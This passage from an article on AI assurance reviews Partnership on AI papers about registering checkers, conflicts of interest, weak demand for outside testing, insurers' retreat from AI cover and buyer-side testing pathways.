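A hospital that received a favourable report on a diagnostic system could then look up the checker's record before relying on the report. PAI also suggests that checkers' contracts let the professional body see client information when it reviews their work. That would help the body judge whether an assessment was careful or only well written.

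Most of these arrangements are not yet in place. In the UK, a consortium plans to develop a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. Such arrangements would also leave a conflict of interest if the company under review pays the checker. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. This happened even though accountancy already had professional standards and licences. PAI's suggestion that funders support nonprofit checkers would do more to address the conflict than a register would, because it gives some checkers another source of income.

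### Why few companies ask for checking

The Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* argues that companies seek outside checking because of regulation, liability or market expectations. All three incentives are often weak. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* lists four reasons for the low demand: regulators' expectations are unclear, and organisations don't know what checkers can offer, worry about exposing proprietary systems, and know too little about the risks of new systems.

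Buyers also have little reason to pay for checking until they trust the checkers, but checkers need customers to gain experience and build a record. Checkers told PAI that monitoring a system once it is in use is the service customers request least often, although that is when an AI agent can do real damage.

At a workshop that PAI co-hosted in Glasgow, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation as one of the most promising ways to increase demand for assurance, and 41% chose greater transparency, such as registers of AI uses and incident reporting. The audience was mostly people interested in assurance, some of whom would gain business if the law required it. They may still be right, but legislation depends on politics, and Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body and PAI partner, saw the appetite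 for new AI rules weakening in 2025.

Imperial College London found some of the same obstacles in UK defence and security, including confusion about what checkers offer and barriers to sharing information. Slow procurement and a lack of funding also limited demand, while the danger of very serious errors and the need to test suppliers' claims increased it. These findings from a separate source support PAI's account, though a defence ministry has secrecy rules and risks that most buyers don't.

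Insurers could create demand for outside checks by offering cheaper cover for AI systems that have had one. For now, many are instead asking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of these requests. PAI had already cautioned that insurance was not a ready-made way to promote assurance and would mainly address legal liability. Insurers would have little reason to ask for a check on harms for which nobody can successfully sue.

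The fourth paper in the series, Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, describes the problem from the buyer's side. An AI vendor loses nothing by refusing to provide evidence comparable to a car's stopping distance, which a car dealer would have to give to make a sale. Buyers often have only a demonstration, the vendor's claims and a benchmark score, which may be a poor guide to how the system will handle noisy data or unusual requests. The paper proposes defining what "good" means for a particular use, designing tests for it and reporting the results in a form different readers can understand.

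Resaro, a PAI partner that sells AI testing, led the paper and carried out all three of its case studies. Resaro's description of the market is plausible, but the company stands to gain if buyers accept it. Independent evidence that tested systems fail less often, or that buyers who commission tests make better choices, would be more persuasive than further examples from a testing company.

PAI also recommends that governments require assurance when they buy or fund AI. A health service could do this in its next contract, without a new law, by asking every bidder for an outside test of its system on patient records like those the health service holds. Bidders would then have a commercial reason to give outside testers access, and the health service could compare the results before choosing a system.
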